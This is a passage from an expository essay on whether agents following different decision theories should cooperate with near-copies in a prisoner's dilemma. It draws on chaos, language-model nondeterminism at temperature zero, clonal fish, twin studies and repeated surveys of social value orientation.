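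Noise does far more harm to prediction when an agent uses it to make the decision. One of Hofstadter's friends, Chris Morgan, gave up on predicting the others and flipped a coin, which came up for cooperating. The fact that he flipped a coin may have been some evidence that other people were equally baffled, but the result was no evidence about the others.

In a thought experiment that many people find persuasive, you practise the dilemma many times with toy money before playing for real. An exact copy with identical inputs would match you every time, even if you spun round with your eyes shut and hit the first button you saw. After enough rounds, you might feel that you controlled the copy's hand.

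The feeling would not last long against a near-copy. Suppose you decide to cooperate if the next sentence you make up has an odd number of letters. If your near-copy uses the same rule but words its sentence slightly differently, your choices will match only by chance. People choose on whims when nothing is at stake, and whims depend on the details that imperfect copying changes. A million dollars would give both agents a strong shared reason to think about the payoffs instead. Only agreement under those incentives matters, so a poor record in practice rounds is weak evidence against cooperating when the money is real. This is a plausible guess about psychology, not a measured result. Real stakes also make it more tempting to look for a way to cheat the copy, which an agent has no reason to do with toy money.

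A difference in information matters more than a difference such as a hat. Suppose a light comes on in the original's room to show that the copy has already chosen, but not what it chose. The copy saw no such light. The light doesn't change the payoffs or how the agents came to be alike, but the original now has to ask whether the copy is more likely to have cooperated without seeing a light if the original cooperates after seeing one.

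People do seem to respond to lights of this kind. *An illusion of control modulates the reluctance to tempt fate* (2011) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Morris, Sim and Girotto. Players cooperated more often when their opponent had yet to choose than when the opponent had already made a choice unknown to them. The three psychologists concluded that an illusion of control was partly responsible. Whatever the explanation, a copy of such a player would be less dependable when only one of the two sees the light, because the light alone can change what a player chooses.

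Hofstadter thought that the light should make no difference to a good reasoner. He asks the reader to imagine that the other players' answers are lying on the table in sealed envelopes. If the reader is persuaded to defect by the thought that those answers can't change now, the same thought was just as persuasive to the people who filled the envelopes. He compares this to finding a mistake in one's own division and changing 49 to 39. The correction changes one's belief about what the other people's envelopes have contained all along, without changing the answers inside. But his argument needs the others to have had the same thought, and an agent whose light stayed off may not have had it.

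If someone opens the envelope and shows the original what the copy chose, the dependence disappears. The original then knows which column of the table it is in, so it should defect under both EDT and CDT. The textbook chapter includes an exercise on how strange this can be for a follower of EDT, who in Newcomb's problem would pay £500 *not* to find out what is in the opaque box.

### When the original knows which way it leans

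The original may be able to screen off its own choice by introspection alone. Scott Buresh, another of Hofstadter's friends, assumed that everyone would go through the same mental process as he had. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that six or seven of the twenty would. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. His prediction was very accurate. Once he had used his inclination as evidence about the others, he saw no further evidence in his act.

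Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence* of EDT. It began as an answer to the smoking lesion problem. The textbook chapter replaces the lesion with a gene and supposes that the gene causes smoking by giving people a desire to smoke. Someone who feels this desire (the "tickle") already has evidence of having the gene. Among people who feel it, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't. Smoking therefore adds no evidence, and a follower of EDT may smoke.

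*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) recounts how the philosopher Ellery Eells generalised the argument. Eells argued that anything that links a rational agent's act to a fact the agent can't affect must operate through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires (its *metatickle*) therefore knows everything its act could reveal. Richard Jeffrey applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Once a prisoner has finished deliberating and knows what he now prefers, he knows almost as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

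The score model shows how this would work for copies. If the original knows that its score is 1 and that ρ is 0.9, it can see from the table that the copy has a 98% chance of cooperating. That chance is the same whichever button the original presses, so the dependence is zero and a follower of EDT should defect. But in the model, the score is supposed to determine what the original does, and a score of 1 means that it cooperates. If knowing the score leads the original to defect, 1 was not its final score.

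Buresh's argument has the same gap. He used his own initial inclination to predict what the others would choose, then reasoned his way to a different choice. If they resembled him as closely as he assumed, they would have gone on to reason the same way, and he should have expected nearly all of them to defect. Hofstadter complains that Buresh didn't account for other cool-headed people calculating too.

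So the defence has to describe where deliberation ends, and Brian Skyrms found that the end point may be a problem. In his model, an agent that is unsure what it will do keeps shifting towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As it becomes surer, it learns more about itself, and the act provides less new evidence, and eventually none.

Skyrms worked with Newcomb's problem, but his argument carries over to copies. Suppose the original gives itself and its copy the same probability x of cooperating. In the 5/3/1/0 game, cooperating then has the higher value if dependence exceeds (1 + x)/(3 + x), which rises from 1/3 when x is 0 to 1/2 when x is 1. Suppose also that dependence is 4x(1 − x), which is 1 when the original is evenly undecided and 0 when it is certain. An original that starts out less than about 10% inclined to cooperate moves towards certain defection. One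 that starts anywhere above that settles at about 86%, because defecting has the higher value if it becomes more inclined to cooperate than this, and cooperating has the higher value if it becomes slightly less inclined. It never reaches the firm decision to defect that the tickle defence predicts.

Eells replied by giving the agent an urge to make up its mind. Huttegger objects that this amounts to a new theory. He instead drops the assumption that the agent stops examining itself once its options look equally good, because he sees no reason why a careful agent would. In his model self-examination continues, the act gradually loses its value as evidence, and the agent ends up certain to take both boxes. Copies that reasoned this way would defect.

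Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he wanted a decision theory that also advises everyone else, including people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that a comparison between two theories should use the best version of each. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't help an actual agent decide whether to trust its copy.

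Huttegger also accepts that the reconciliation can fail. It works for an agent that acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that its choice comes entirely from its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. It may not work for an agent that thinks someone else knows more than it does about how it decides. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argued that even ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would sometimes disagree, though his examples include problems where neither act dominates, unlike the prisoner's dilemma.

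The tickle defence is particularly weak for copies, because a copy inherits the quirks that the original can't inspect in itself, and these still affect the copy's choice. Suppose the original feels evenly balanced but can't read its own score exactly. At ρ = 0.9, agreement stays above 5/7 if the original's remaining uncertainty about its score is at least 0.39 of the score's usual spread. At ρ = 0.99, an uncertainty of 0.11 is enough. With a better copy, the original must therefore know its score more exactly before its choice stops being informative.

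Self-knowledge that accurate would also lower the copies' payoffs. Two copies that knew themselves perfectly and followed the tickle defence to its end would both defect and get 1 each, while two with slightly imperfect self-knowledge could both cooperate and get 3 each.

### Exploiting a noticed difference

An original that accepts all this may still notice that its hat is blue and the copy's is red, and conclude that because they differ, it can defect while the copy cooperates.

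But this thought works equally well in red, because it depends only on there being a difference, and the copy can see a difference too. If the thought lowers the original's score, it probably lowers the copy's by about as much. Another participant in the discussion about twins makes the same point in reverse, saying that if you don't act on the idea that you can take advantage of your twin, your twin is less likely to act on it too.

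Hofstadter says that the temptation to defect comes from hoping for asymmetry, and he illustrates the problem with two concerts on the same night. You are set on going to the first, but would love a report on the second from your friend Jane, who hears music just as you do. But Jane will be at the first concert for the same reasons as you. If her taste were different enough to send her to the second, her report would be less useful to you. Similarly, an original that counts on its copy to cooperate because they think alike can't also count on the copy to miss an argument for defecting that the original has just found convincing.

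Believing that the hats matter can be self-fulfilling. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines a *self-confirming linking* as a claimed connection between two agents' decisions that becomes true if both believe it. For example, if both agents believe they will decide alike, they will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The paper interprets CDT as accepting a different self-confirming linking, in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent. Two copies who conclude that their hats have made them independent will both defect, leaving each worse off than if both had cooperated.

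The thought is more dangerous when only one agent can have it, as in the light example, where the copy had no light to reason about. Suppose the original thinks it and its copy share one of three dispositions. *Firm* agents cooperate even when they notice an advantage. *Soft* agents cooperate unless they notice one. *Hard* agents always defect. The original assigns these dispositions probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, respectively.

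If both agents notice an advantage, firm pairs cooperate and all others defect. The choices always match, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. If only the original notices one, its cooperation still shows that both are firm, so cooperating is worth 3. But if it defects, there is a 40/60, or two-thirds, chance that both are soft and the copy has cooperated, so defecting is worth 3.67. Defecting therefore has the higher expected value when only the original notices an advantage, even for a follower of EDT who regards its choice as strong evidence about its own character.

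Defecting is better only if soft agents outnumber hard ones, because otherwise a defection is more likely to mean that both agents are defectors. The stakes matter even more than the proportions. In Lewis's million-dollar game with the same proportions, defecting would be worth about $668,000, compared with $1 million for cooperating.

A thought that only one of the two has is also rarer than it seems. If the copy knows how the experiment works, it can foresee that the original will see a light and be tempted to defect, and it may defect in self-defence. The original would need an advantage that the copy neither has nor suspects. It would also need to be right about this, even though the copy may be equally sure that it has noticed something the original missed.

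Suspicion alone can undermine cooperation, as Hofstadter shows with a game he credits to his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until you wonder whether someone else might waver. Then you notice that you are wavering yourself, so the others probably are too, which is a much stronger reason to press. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt*. If the others decide independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff as long as each has less than about an 11% chance of pressing. Someone playing with near-copies could put the chance above that just by taking their own hesitation as evidence that the others are hesitating too.

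In some games, copies do better if they base their choices on their hats. If T is 7 instead of 5, one copy defecting while the other cooperates yields a total of 7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Before seeing its hat, each copy would prefer the rule "blue defects, red cooperates" to mutual cooperation, because the rule gives it an even chance of 7 or nothing, an average of 3.5, instead of a certain 3. But the copy that turns out to be wearing red must then follow the rule and cooperate, even though it will get nothing.

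## How differences grow with time

An original and its copy may be almost identical at first and still choose differently a year later. Two processes drive them apart. In *amplification*, a tiny difference grows through the agent's own workings, as when a rounding error changes one word of a program's output and that word changes every sentence after it. In *accumulation*, the agents have separate experiences. For example, the copy might lose a friend or read a book that the original never opens. *Stabilising forces* counteract both processes. Settled values, similar incentives and reasons strong enough for either agent to rediscover can still lead both to the same choice, even when they have little else in common.

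### How small errors grow, and where they stop

In a *chaotic* system, the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially at first, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Suppose a copying machine gets one quantity wrong by a billionth of its size, and the error doubles every hour. After 30 hours, the error is as large as the quantity. A machine a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only ten hours, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

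The gap between two copies stops growing once they are as far apart as any two unrelated states of the same system. Two weather simulations that start almost identically may differ on whether it rains on a given day next month, but both will have warmer summers than winters because the Earth's tilt, which determines the seasons, is the same in both.

Agreement on a considered choice can last in the same way. If two marbles in a basin with two hollows get slightly different pushes, they take different paths, but both end up in the same hollow unless they pass close to the ridge in between. One hollow stands for cooperating, the other for defecting, and the ridge for a score of zero in the previous section's model. If passing thoughts and moods account for a fifth of the variance in each agent's score, amplification scrambles them completely, and the rest is stable, then the correlation between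 the scores soon falls from 1 to 0.8 and stays there. The agents then agree about 80% of the time. In the 5/3/1/0 game, amplification alone would make the copy too unreliable only if passing thoughts and moods accounted for more than about 38% of the variance.

Brain tissue seems to combine this kind of chaos with some resistance to it. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and resumed it twice, using different random numbers for the molecular noise in the cells. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the resumed runs were not measurably more alike than unrelated ones. The noise sped up the divergence but wasn't essential.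 When both runs used the same random numbers, one extra spike in one neuron still made them diverge.

But weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, briefly overcame the chaos in the simulated cortex, and neurons fired at times that were reliable to within milliseconds. If real brains behave similarly, two copied brains would differ in detail before either had heard the end of a question, but hearing the same question would make part of their activity match again. The simulation doesn't model decisions, so it can't show how often whole brains would choose alike.

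### A thousand runs of one prompt

Amplification is easier to measure in language models. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every candidate token. At a *temperature* of zero, it picks the highest-scoring one, so in principle the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same text each time, as a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows. The lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for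 the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is that computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied. The model then computes every later token from text that includes the changed one.

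Thinking Machines Lab argues that the server itself is deterministic, since an identical set of requests would produce identical outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise separates the effect of batches from the randomness of sampling. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator controls only the sampling. So for two copies on shared servers to have identical inputs, the other users' requests in their batches would have to match too.

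Engineers can remove this dependence on other users' requests. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 runs were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of its two deterministic versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Ordinary routines don't always make outputs diverge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through a smaller model, first alone and then in four different batches. Only one of the four batches changed the output, starting at token 58.

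Counting distinct texts overstates the disagreement that matters. The runs that split after token 102 gave compatible birthplaces, since Queens is part of New York City. When an original predicts its copy, it matters most whether different texts lead to the same answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this with maths and programming problems. They ran four models at temperature zero under twelve setups, varying the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. One was a 7-billion-parameter *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, more than 90% of its texts diverged under the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Some splits occurred where two words were almost equally likely, such as one where the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Yet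 its accuracy on the 500 problems had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the twelve setups. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviation was 9.15 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely, only 2.2% of the texts on the larger set diverged, and accuracy on the competition problems didn't vary.

These figures describe total scores, which can hide disagreement, because two runs with the same score might each solve five problems that the other misses. We can still roughly estimate how often runs disagree. If results on different problems vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.04 points on 500 problems implies that one run would be right and the other wrong on about 11% of them. On the thirty competition problems, the implied figure is about half. The model's scores on those problems varied about as much as if rounding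 errors had made each answer right or wrong with equal probability, which would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

Twelve setups are too few to make these estimates precise, and difficulty alone doesn't explain them. For a second reasoning model, the same calculation gives 25% disagreement on the larger set and 13% on the competition. A model can agree with itself both on problems it reliably solves and on problems it reliably fails. Rounding errors matter most for problems at the edge of its ability.

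### Clones in identical tanks

The runs in these tests lasted for a few thousand tokens. Genetically identical animals show how differences develop over weeks and months.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, studied 26 Amazon mollies, a species that reproduces by cloning and needs no parental care. They moved each fish into a separate, identical tank straight after birth and photographed it every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. The fish already differed on the first day. About 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed was between fish, and the rest was within each fish from hour to hour. Neither body size nor which of eight mothers a fish came from explained the differences.

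Over the next ten weeks, the differences between the fish grew, and a fish's behaviour in the first week still predicted its behaviour in the tenth. Laskowski and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of positive feedback. For example, a slightly more active fish might explore more, which would make it more active still. This would combine amplification with accumulation, because a small initial difference would lead the fish to different experiences, which would then increase the difference.

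The initial difference might come from chance events in development, the mother's condition, or something that happened in the hours before the fish reached their tanks. *Born This Way*, a later study of the same species, also traces individuality to before birth and finds that it persists under ecological stress. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) gave some mollies more social experience than others and found that the level of individuality stayed the same.

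Genetically identical mice also become less alike when they share an enclosure. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 of them for 12 weeks in a large, varied cage, and they increasingly differed in how widely they roamed. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, kept 40 mice in a stimulating environment for three months and 40 in standard cages. The stimulating environment made the mice more varied on some measures but not on others. Mice in the same surroundings can evidently have different experiences, since each explores different parts of the cage at different times.

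None of these animals faced a dilemma, and swimming speed provides little evidence about whether two agents would reason alike. A newborn clone is also a much poorer copy than a duplicate of an adult mind would be, because it shares the original's genes but none of its habits or memories. Laskowski and colleagues found that as the fish got older, their behaviour better predicted how they would behave several weeks later. If people are similar, a copied adult would diverge from its original more slowly than a newborn clone does.

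### What twins show about dependence

Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent of copied people. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier experiments in which American and Swedish twins played a trust game. In this game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Influences that twins don't share, together with measurement error, accounted for 82% of the variation in trust in the United States and 68% in Sweden. Genes and family background, which identical twins share, accounted for the rest. This implies that the correlation in trust between identical twins was about 0.18 in the United States and 0.32 in Sweden.

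Hiraishi and colleagues ran their own public goods experiment with twins. Each player had 20 points and could invest any number of them in the pool of a four-person group, which was multiplied by 1.6. Twins sat on opposite sides of the hall and didn't know who was in their group. Among 98 identical pairs, the correlation between the twins' investments was 0.05 when they invested without knowing what the others had done, and 0.21 when they were told that the others had invested heavily. Estimates from an online version with 64 identical pairs imply higher correlations, of about 0.32 and 0.41.

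When a choice has two options and both twins cooperate at the same overall rate, this kind of correlation equals dependence. At face value, a dependence of 0.32 would easily justify cooperating in the million-dollar game, which requires 0.001, but would fall just short in the 5/3/1/0 game, which requires at least 1/3 whatever the overall rate of cooperation. The comparison is rough because players in these experiments chose amounts of money, not one of two options.

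A twin correlation may also be higher or lower than the dependence that matters to a particular twin. It measures how well an outsider who knows only that two people are twins can predict one's choice from the other's. A twin who knows that she grew up in a generous family can already partly predict her sister's choice from that, so she learns less about it from her own choice.

The correlation can also be too low, because it leaves out anything that everybody shares. If every participant saw the same decisive reason to invest all 20 points, they would all do so, leaving no variation from which to calculate a correlation. But a participant who hadn't yet worked out that reason could still learn what her twin would conclude by reaching her own conclusion, as the schoolgirl with the long division could. Twin studies measure only how much more alike twins are than strangers, so they miss what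 any two careful reasoners would have in common.

In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged from 10 to 82, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each twin against the other. Identical twins cooperated more often and sustained cooperation better. This is weak evidence about distant copies that choose only once, because the twins could respond to each other's earlier moves and identical twins may simply feel closer to each other.

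Similarity can even produce conflict. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, had 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of children in Singapore pull on an apparatus to win marbles. The fraternal pairs competed more, as expected, when the twins had to take turns at winning, but the identical pairs competed more when every success rewarded both twins, because they fought over which end of the apparatus each would use. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin was securely dominant.

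*Tacit coordination*, which means reaching the same answer without conferring, comes closer to reasoning from a copy. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins" (unrelated siblings of the same age). The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions both for themselves and with the aim of matching their sibling. Identical twins agreed significantly more than the other two groups. Virtual twins also grow up together, so a shared home can't be the whole explanation. But both children wanted to match, so neither was tempted to exploit the other, as they would have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

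### The same person, years later

A person and their later self are another pair of near-copies, with far more in common than twins. Seventy-three people took part in both of Hiraishi and colleagues' studies, about three years apart. When they chose without knowing what others had done, the correlation between their first and second investments was only 0.24. The rules and settings differed somewhat, but this result suggests that the low twin correlations partly reflect how noisy a single choice is. Twins' choices are unlikely to predict each other much better than a person's earlier choice predicts their later one.

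Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) provide a fuller record in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*. They surveyed American online workers in six waves between 2015 and 2019, starting with 1,009 people. The main test used six decisions about dividing money to measure *social value orientation*, the weight someone gives to another person's payoff. Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 60, 20 and 0, which are 20 times those in the 5/3/1/0 game.

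Scores for social value orientation correlated with the same people's earlier scores at 0.79 after one week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. So the correlation fell about as much in the first week as in the rest of the four years. This fits the distinction between the three processes. The early drop probably comes from passing states and careless answers, which would separate two copies almost at once. The slow decline afterwards looks like accumulated experience, and the correlation that remains after four years suggests a lasting core. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of measures of risk preference uses a similar breakdown into random error, lasting differences and the speed of change. It estimates that about three quarters of the variation between people in behavioural tests of risk-taking is random error.

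Some parts of a person's values are more stable than others. In Frei and colleagues' panel, the decision between helping and harming another person had a correlation of 0.55 over four years. The correlation was only 0.24 for the decision between being fair and being self-sacrificing, both of which benefit the other person. Participants were fairly consistent about whether to consider someone else's payoff but much less consistent about how much weight to give it. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma were also less stable than social value orientation as a whole. This is discouraging for someone relying on a copy to choose as they do, although people playing for a few cents have little reason to think hard.

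A group's average can stay stable while its members change. Volk, Thoeni and Ruigrok (2012) measured the cooperation preferences of the same group repeatedly over five months and found them very stable on average, but less stable for individuals. If 40% of people cooperate every year, they may not be the same people each time. An original needs to know whether its own copy has changed, which it can't learn from the average.

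A different problem arises when an original and its copy change in the same direction. Frei and colleagues' participants became slightly more selfish on average over the six waves. If an original and its copy both drift this way, they may end up defecting out of habit. They would then agree often, but that agreement would give neither of them a reason to cooperate.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how long a copy might remain useful. Its rates are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for copied minds.

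Suppose each agent is disposed either to cooperate or to defect, and the original considers the two equally likely. The agents have the same disposition at the moment of copying, and each then flips independently at a rate of μ times a year. They agree whenever the total number of flips between them is even. A pair that agrees stops agreeing at a rate of 2μ, because either agent may flip, and a pair that disagrees comes back into agreement at the same rate. The agreement rate after t years is therefore

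(1 + e^(−4μt))/2,

and dependence is e^(−4μt). If μ is 0.1, each agent changes its disposition about once in ten years. Agreement falls below 5/7 after about 2.1 years and below 0.5005 after about 17.

We can represent stabilising forces by adding a permanent shared core. Suppose the choice has a 30% chance of resting on a conviction that neither agent will ever lose, and that otherwise their dispositions flip as before. Dependence is then 0.3 + 0.7e^(−4μt), so it never falls below 0.3. With this core, the copy stays useful for about 4.2 years in the 5/3/1/0 game, twice as long as without it, and for ever in the million-dollar game.

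| Game | Agreement needed | Useful life, no core | Useful life, core of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 20, R = 16, P = 12, S = 1 | 0.83 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 0.71 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Prison terms of 0, 1, 5 and 8 years | 0.67 | 2.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Million-dollar game | 0.5005 | 17 years | No limit |

Halving μ doubles every finite figure in the table. The core matters most when the threshold is low. It adds about eight months in the first game and nearly five years in the third.

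The model assumes that the original doesn't know which disposition it had on the day of the copying. Suppose it remembers being ready to cooperate that day, and there is no permanent core. After 2.1 years, the copy has an 83% chance of still being disposed to cooperate, whatever the original does now. Given the memory, the original's choice provides no further evidence about the copy's, so a follower of EDT should defect. Knowing which choice a permanent core favors would have the same effect. The two choices stay dependent for longer if the original had never considered the question before the split and each agent has to work out the answer now.

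Data on people give a rough idea of realistic rates. If an original and its copy both change at a steady pace, then t years after the split they are about as alike as one person and the same person 2t years later, because each has had t years to change. Frei and colleagues' correlations for two and four years would then apply to copies one and two years after the split. If the scores that decide a dilemma were as stable as social value orientation, the copies would agree about 72% of the time after one year and 70% after two. The 5/3/1/0 game needs 71.4% agreement, so the copy would stop being useful during the second year. This may be optimistic, because choices in the prisoner's dilemma were less stable than social value orientation.

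Calendar time is a poor guide to how many flips have occurred. A program that sits unused on a disk for a century has no chance to change, while a copy that runs a thousand times faster than its original can have 27 years of experience in ten days. One event may also change an agent more than years of routine. Suppose bankruptcy has a 20% chance of reversing an agent's disposition. If only the copy goes bankrupt, dependence falls to 60% of its previous value. When both go bankrupt, it falls to 36% if they react independently and doesn't fall if they react the same way.

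How far two copies can diverge and still have reason to cooperate depends on the payoffs. If two copies start out perfect, then each go bankrupt once and react independently, their dependence falls to 0.36. That is less than the 3/7 (about 0.43) needed for cooperation in the symmetric 5/3/1/0 game. In the million-dollar game, they could each go bankrupt six times and still have reason to cooperate.

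## What decision theories and self-checking programs do with near-copies

Suppose engineers make a long line of copies of the original program. The first is exact, and each later copy has a few more random changes to its code. The last matches the original's choices only half the time, which is no better than chance. The original plays the 5/3/1/0 game once against one of these copies and knows which one it is facing. For simplicity, assume that a copy's probability of matching the original is the same whichever option the original chooses.

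A follower of CDT defects against every copy in the line, however accurate the copy is, because its choice affects none of them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online essay from July 2026, remarks that a follower of CDT can watch a reliable predictor of its choices succeed repeatedly without ever treating the prediction as linked to its choice. The same would be true if it watched a copy match its choices, so experience wouldn't lead it to cooperate.

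A follower of EDT cooperates with the early copies and defects against the late ones, switching where agreement falls to 5/7. The switch is abrupt, but the two choices have nearly the same expected value around that point. At 72% agreement, cooperating is worth 2.16 and defecting 2.12. At 71%, cooperating is worth 2.13 and defecting 2.16.

FDT's advice depends on whether the copy runs the original's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the term *subjunctive dependence* for the link between two agents that implement the same mathematical function. If one of them imagines giving a different output, it must imagine the other giving that output too. The first copy in the line clearly implements the original's function and the last clearly doesn't, but the advice for the copies in between depends on a notion of similarity that FDT still lacks.

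| The near-copy | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has identical code and sits in a differently painted room, which the code ignores | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Has altered code and matches 90% of the time | Defect | Cooperate | Depends on whether the altered code counts as the same procedure |
| Has unrelated code, but a shared hardware fault makes the two match 90% of the time | Defect | Cooperate, unless the original can detect the fault's effect first | Defect |
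| Matches 60% of the time | Defect | Defect | Defect |

An FDT agent ignores the hardware fault for the same reason it ignores the smoking lesion. Altered code is harder to handle, and almost every real near-copy has altered code.

### Two approximations of one theory

The online essay *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that followers of FDT would defect against almost any near-copy they could actually meet. The argument concerns two agents who both accept the theory. The essay presents it using updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but applies it to both theories.

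1. Start with exact copies. Draw a diagram with one node for the output of the decision theory and an arrow from that node to each agent's action. A follower of FDT imagines setting the node to "cooperate" or "defect". Both actions change together, so it cooperates.
2. No real agent can compute what the ideal theory recommends in a complicated situation. It has to approximate, perhaps by estimating expected payoffs from a random sample of outcomes, or by planning with rules of thumb.
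3. Two agents will almost certainly approximate differently, for instance because one has more computing power. They are then running different procedures, and the diagram needs a node for each. Both nodes are downstream of the ideal theory, since each agent is trying to work out what that theory recommends.
4. An agent that imagines setting its own node changes only what lies downstream of it. The copy's node is on another branch, so the copy's choice stays as it was. With that choice fixed, defecting pays more.
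5. An agent that uses conditional probability gets a different result. If its own approximation comes out as "cooperate", then the ideal theory probably recommends cooperating, and so the copy's approximation probably comes out the same way.

Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with probability *a*, their errors are independent, and the theory beforehand seems equally likely to recommend either option. The agents then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so cooperating is the better choice if *a* is above about 0.83.

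EDT has this advantage only while the agents are unsure what the ideal theory recommends. Once they know the recommendation, it screens off one choice from the other: an agent's own choice gives it no further evidence about the other's, so a follower of EDT defects. Reading the shared setting in the source code had the same screening effect for the two randomising programs. The essay's argument is conditional on there being no screening off, but that condition is hard to meet for agents who have read any decision theory.

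The essay acknowledges that the two agents could happen to use the same approximation, but argues that this is too unlikely to help, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and even small differences between them matter. That seems right for two agents built separately who play the 5/3/1/0 game. It is less convincing for near-copies in the million-dollar game, where a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand would be enough.

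The essay compares FDT to a peculiar form of CDT. A causal decision theorist who believes that any physically identical duplicate of her literally *is* her would cooperate with a perfect duplicate, because she would be making "herself" cooperate in both places. But if one room were painted a slightly different shade, the two would no longer be identical, and she would lose her reason to cooperate. According to the essay, FDT allows for more differences, such as paint, but the reason to cooperate still disappears once the procedures differ.

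*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the other agent in a twin dilemma as "running (a close approximation of) my algorithm", and concludes that this agent will output whatever the FDT agent outputs. According to the essay, the passage never explains why a close approximation should be enough.

### Objections to the argument

Perhaps the two agents share the part of the procedure that determines their choices. They might approximate the theory in difficult situations but follow it exactly in easy ones, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma. The diagram would then have one node for "what the theory recommends in easy situations", with arrows to both actions.

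The essay replies that the agents would have to agree exactly on which situations are easy. It treats a procedure as a table that lists an action for every situation, so two tables that differ in one entry are different procedures. An agent with more computing power would follow the ideal theory in more situations, so its table would differ. The agents could avoid this by treating every situation as its own table, but according to the essay, they probably wouldn't have access to a complete list of situations, and there is probably no natural way to divide a continuous range of them. It adds that real decisions are rarely easy in the required sense.

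The demand for identical tables seems too strict. The calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can have different designs, and one might fail on long sums that the other handles, but both still display 7336 for the same reason. If the original cares only about the entry for the dilemma it faces, differences elsewhere in the table shouldn't matter. A reader of the essay objects more broadly that people add logical nodes to a model to predict what happens when they decide, so they can draw whichever nodes do that best. This reply defends FDT when both agents work out the answer exactly, but it helps less when each reaches its answer by a different error-prone method.

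Another suggestion is that some approximation methods stand out, so agents who can't communicate would still settle on the same one. The essay argues that this would also raise the correlation between the agents, which helps EDT at least as much as FDT, and that FDT would need the standard method to be implausibly precise. An agent with more computing power would also have to make its decisions less accurate to match a weaker one.

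The argument also assumes that agents begin with an ideal theory and approximate it. They might instead begin with a few basic principles and develop towards the ideal as they become more capable. According to the essay, two such agents might correlate poorly, because their developers chose different principles or because the agents happened to develop differently. Then even agents that follow EDT might fail to cooperate, but this gives FDT no advantage, since the agents have even less of a common source.

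The most interesting objection is that each agent has partial logical influence over the other's choice. Each agent knows that its copy's approximation depends on the ideal theory, so it could pretend to be that theory and treat its own choice as influencing the copy's to the extent that the copy's approximation is accurate. If both did this, both would cooperate.

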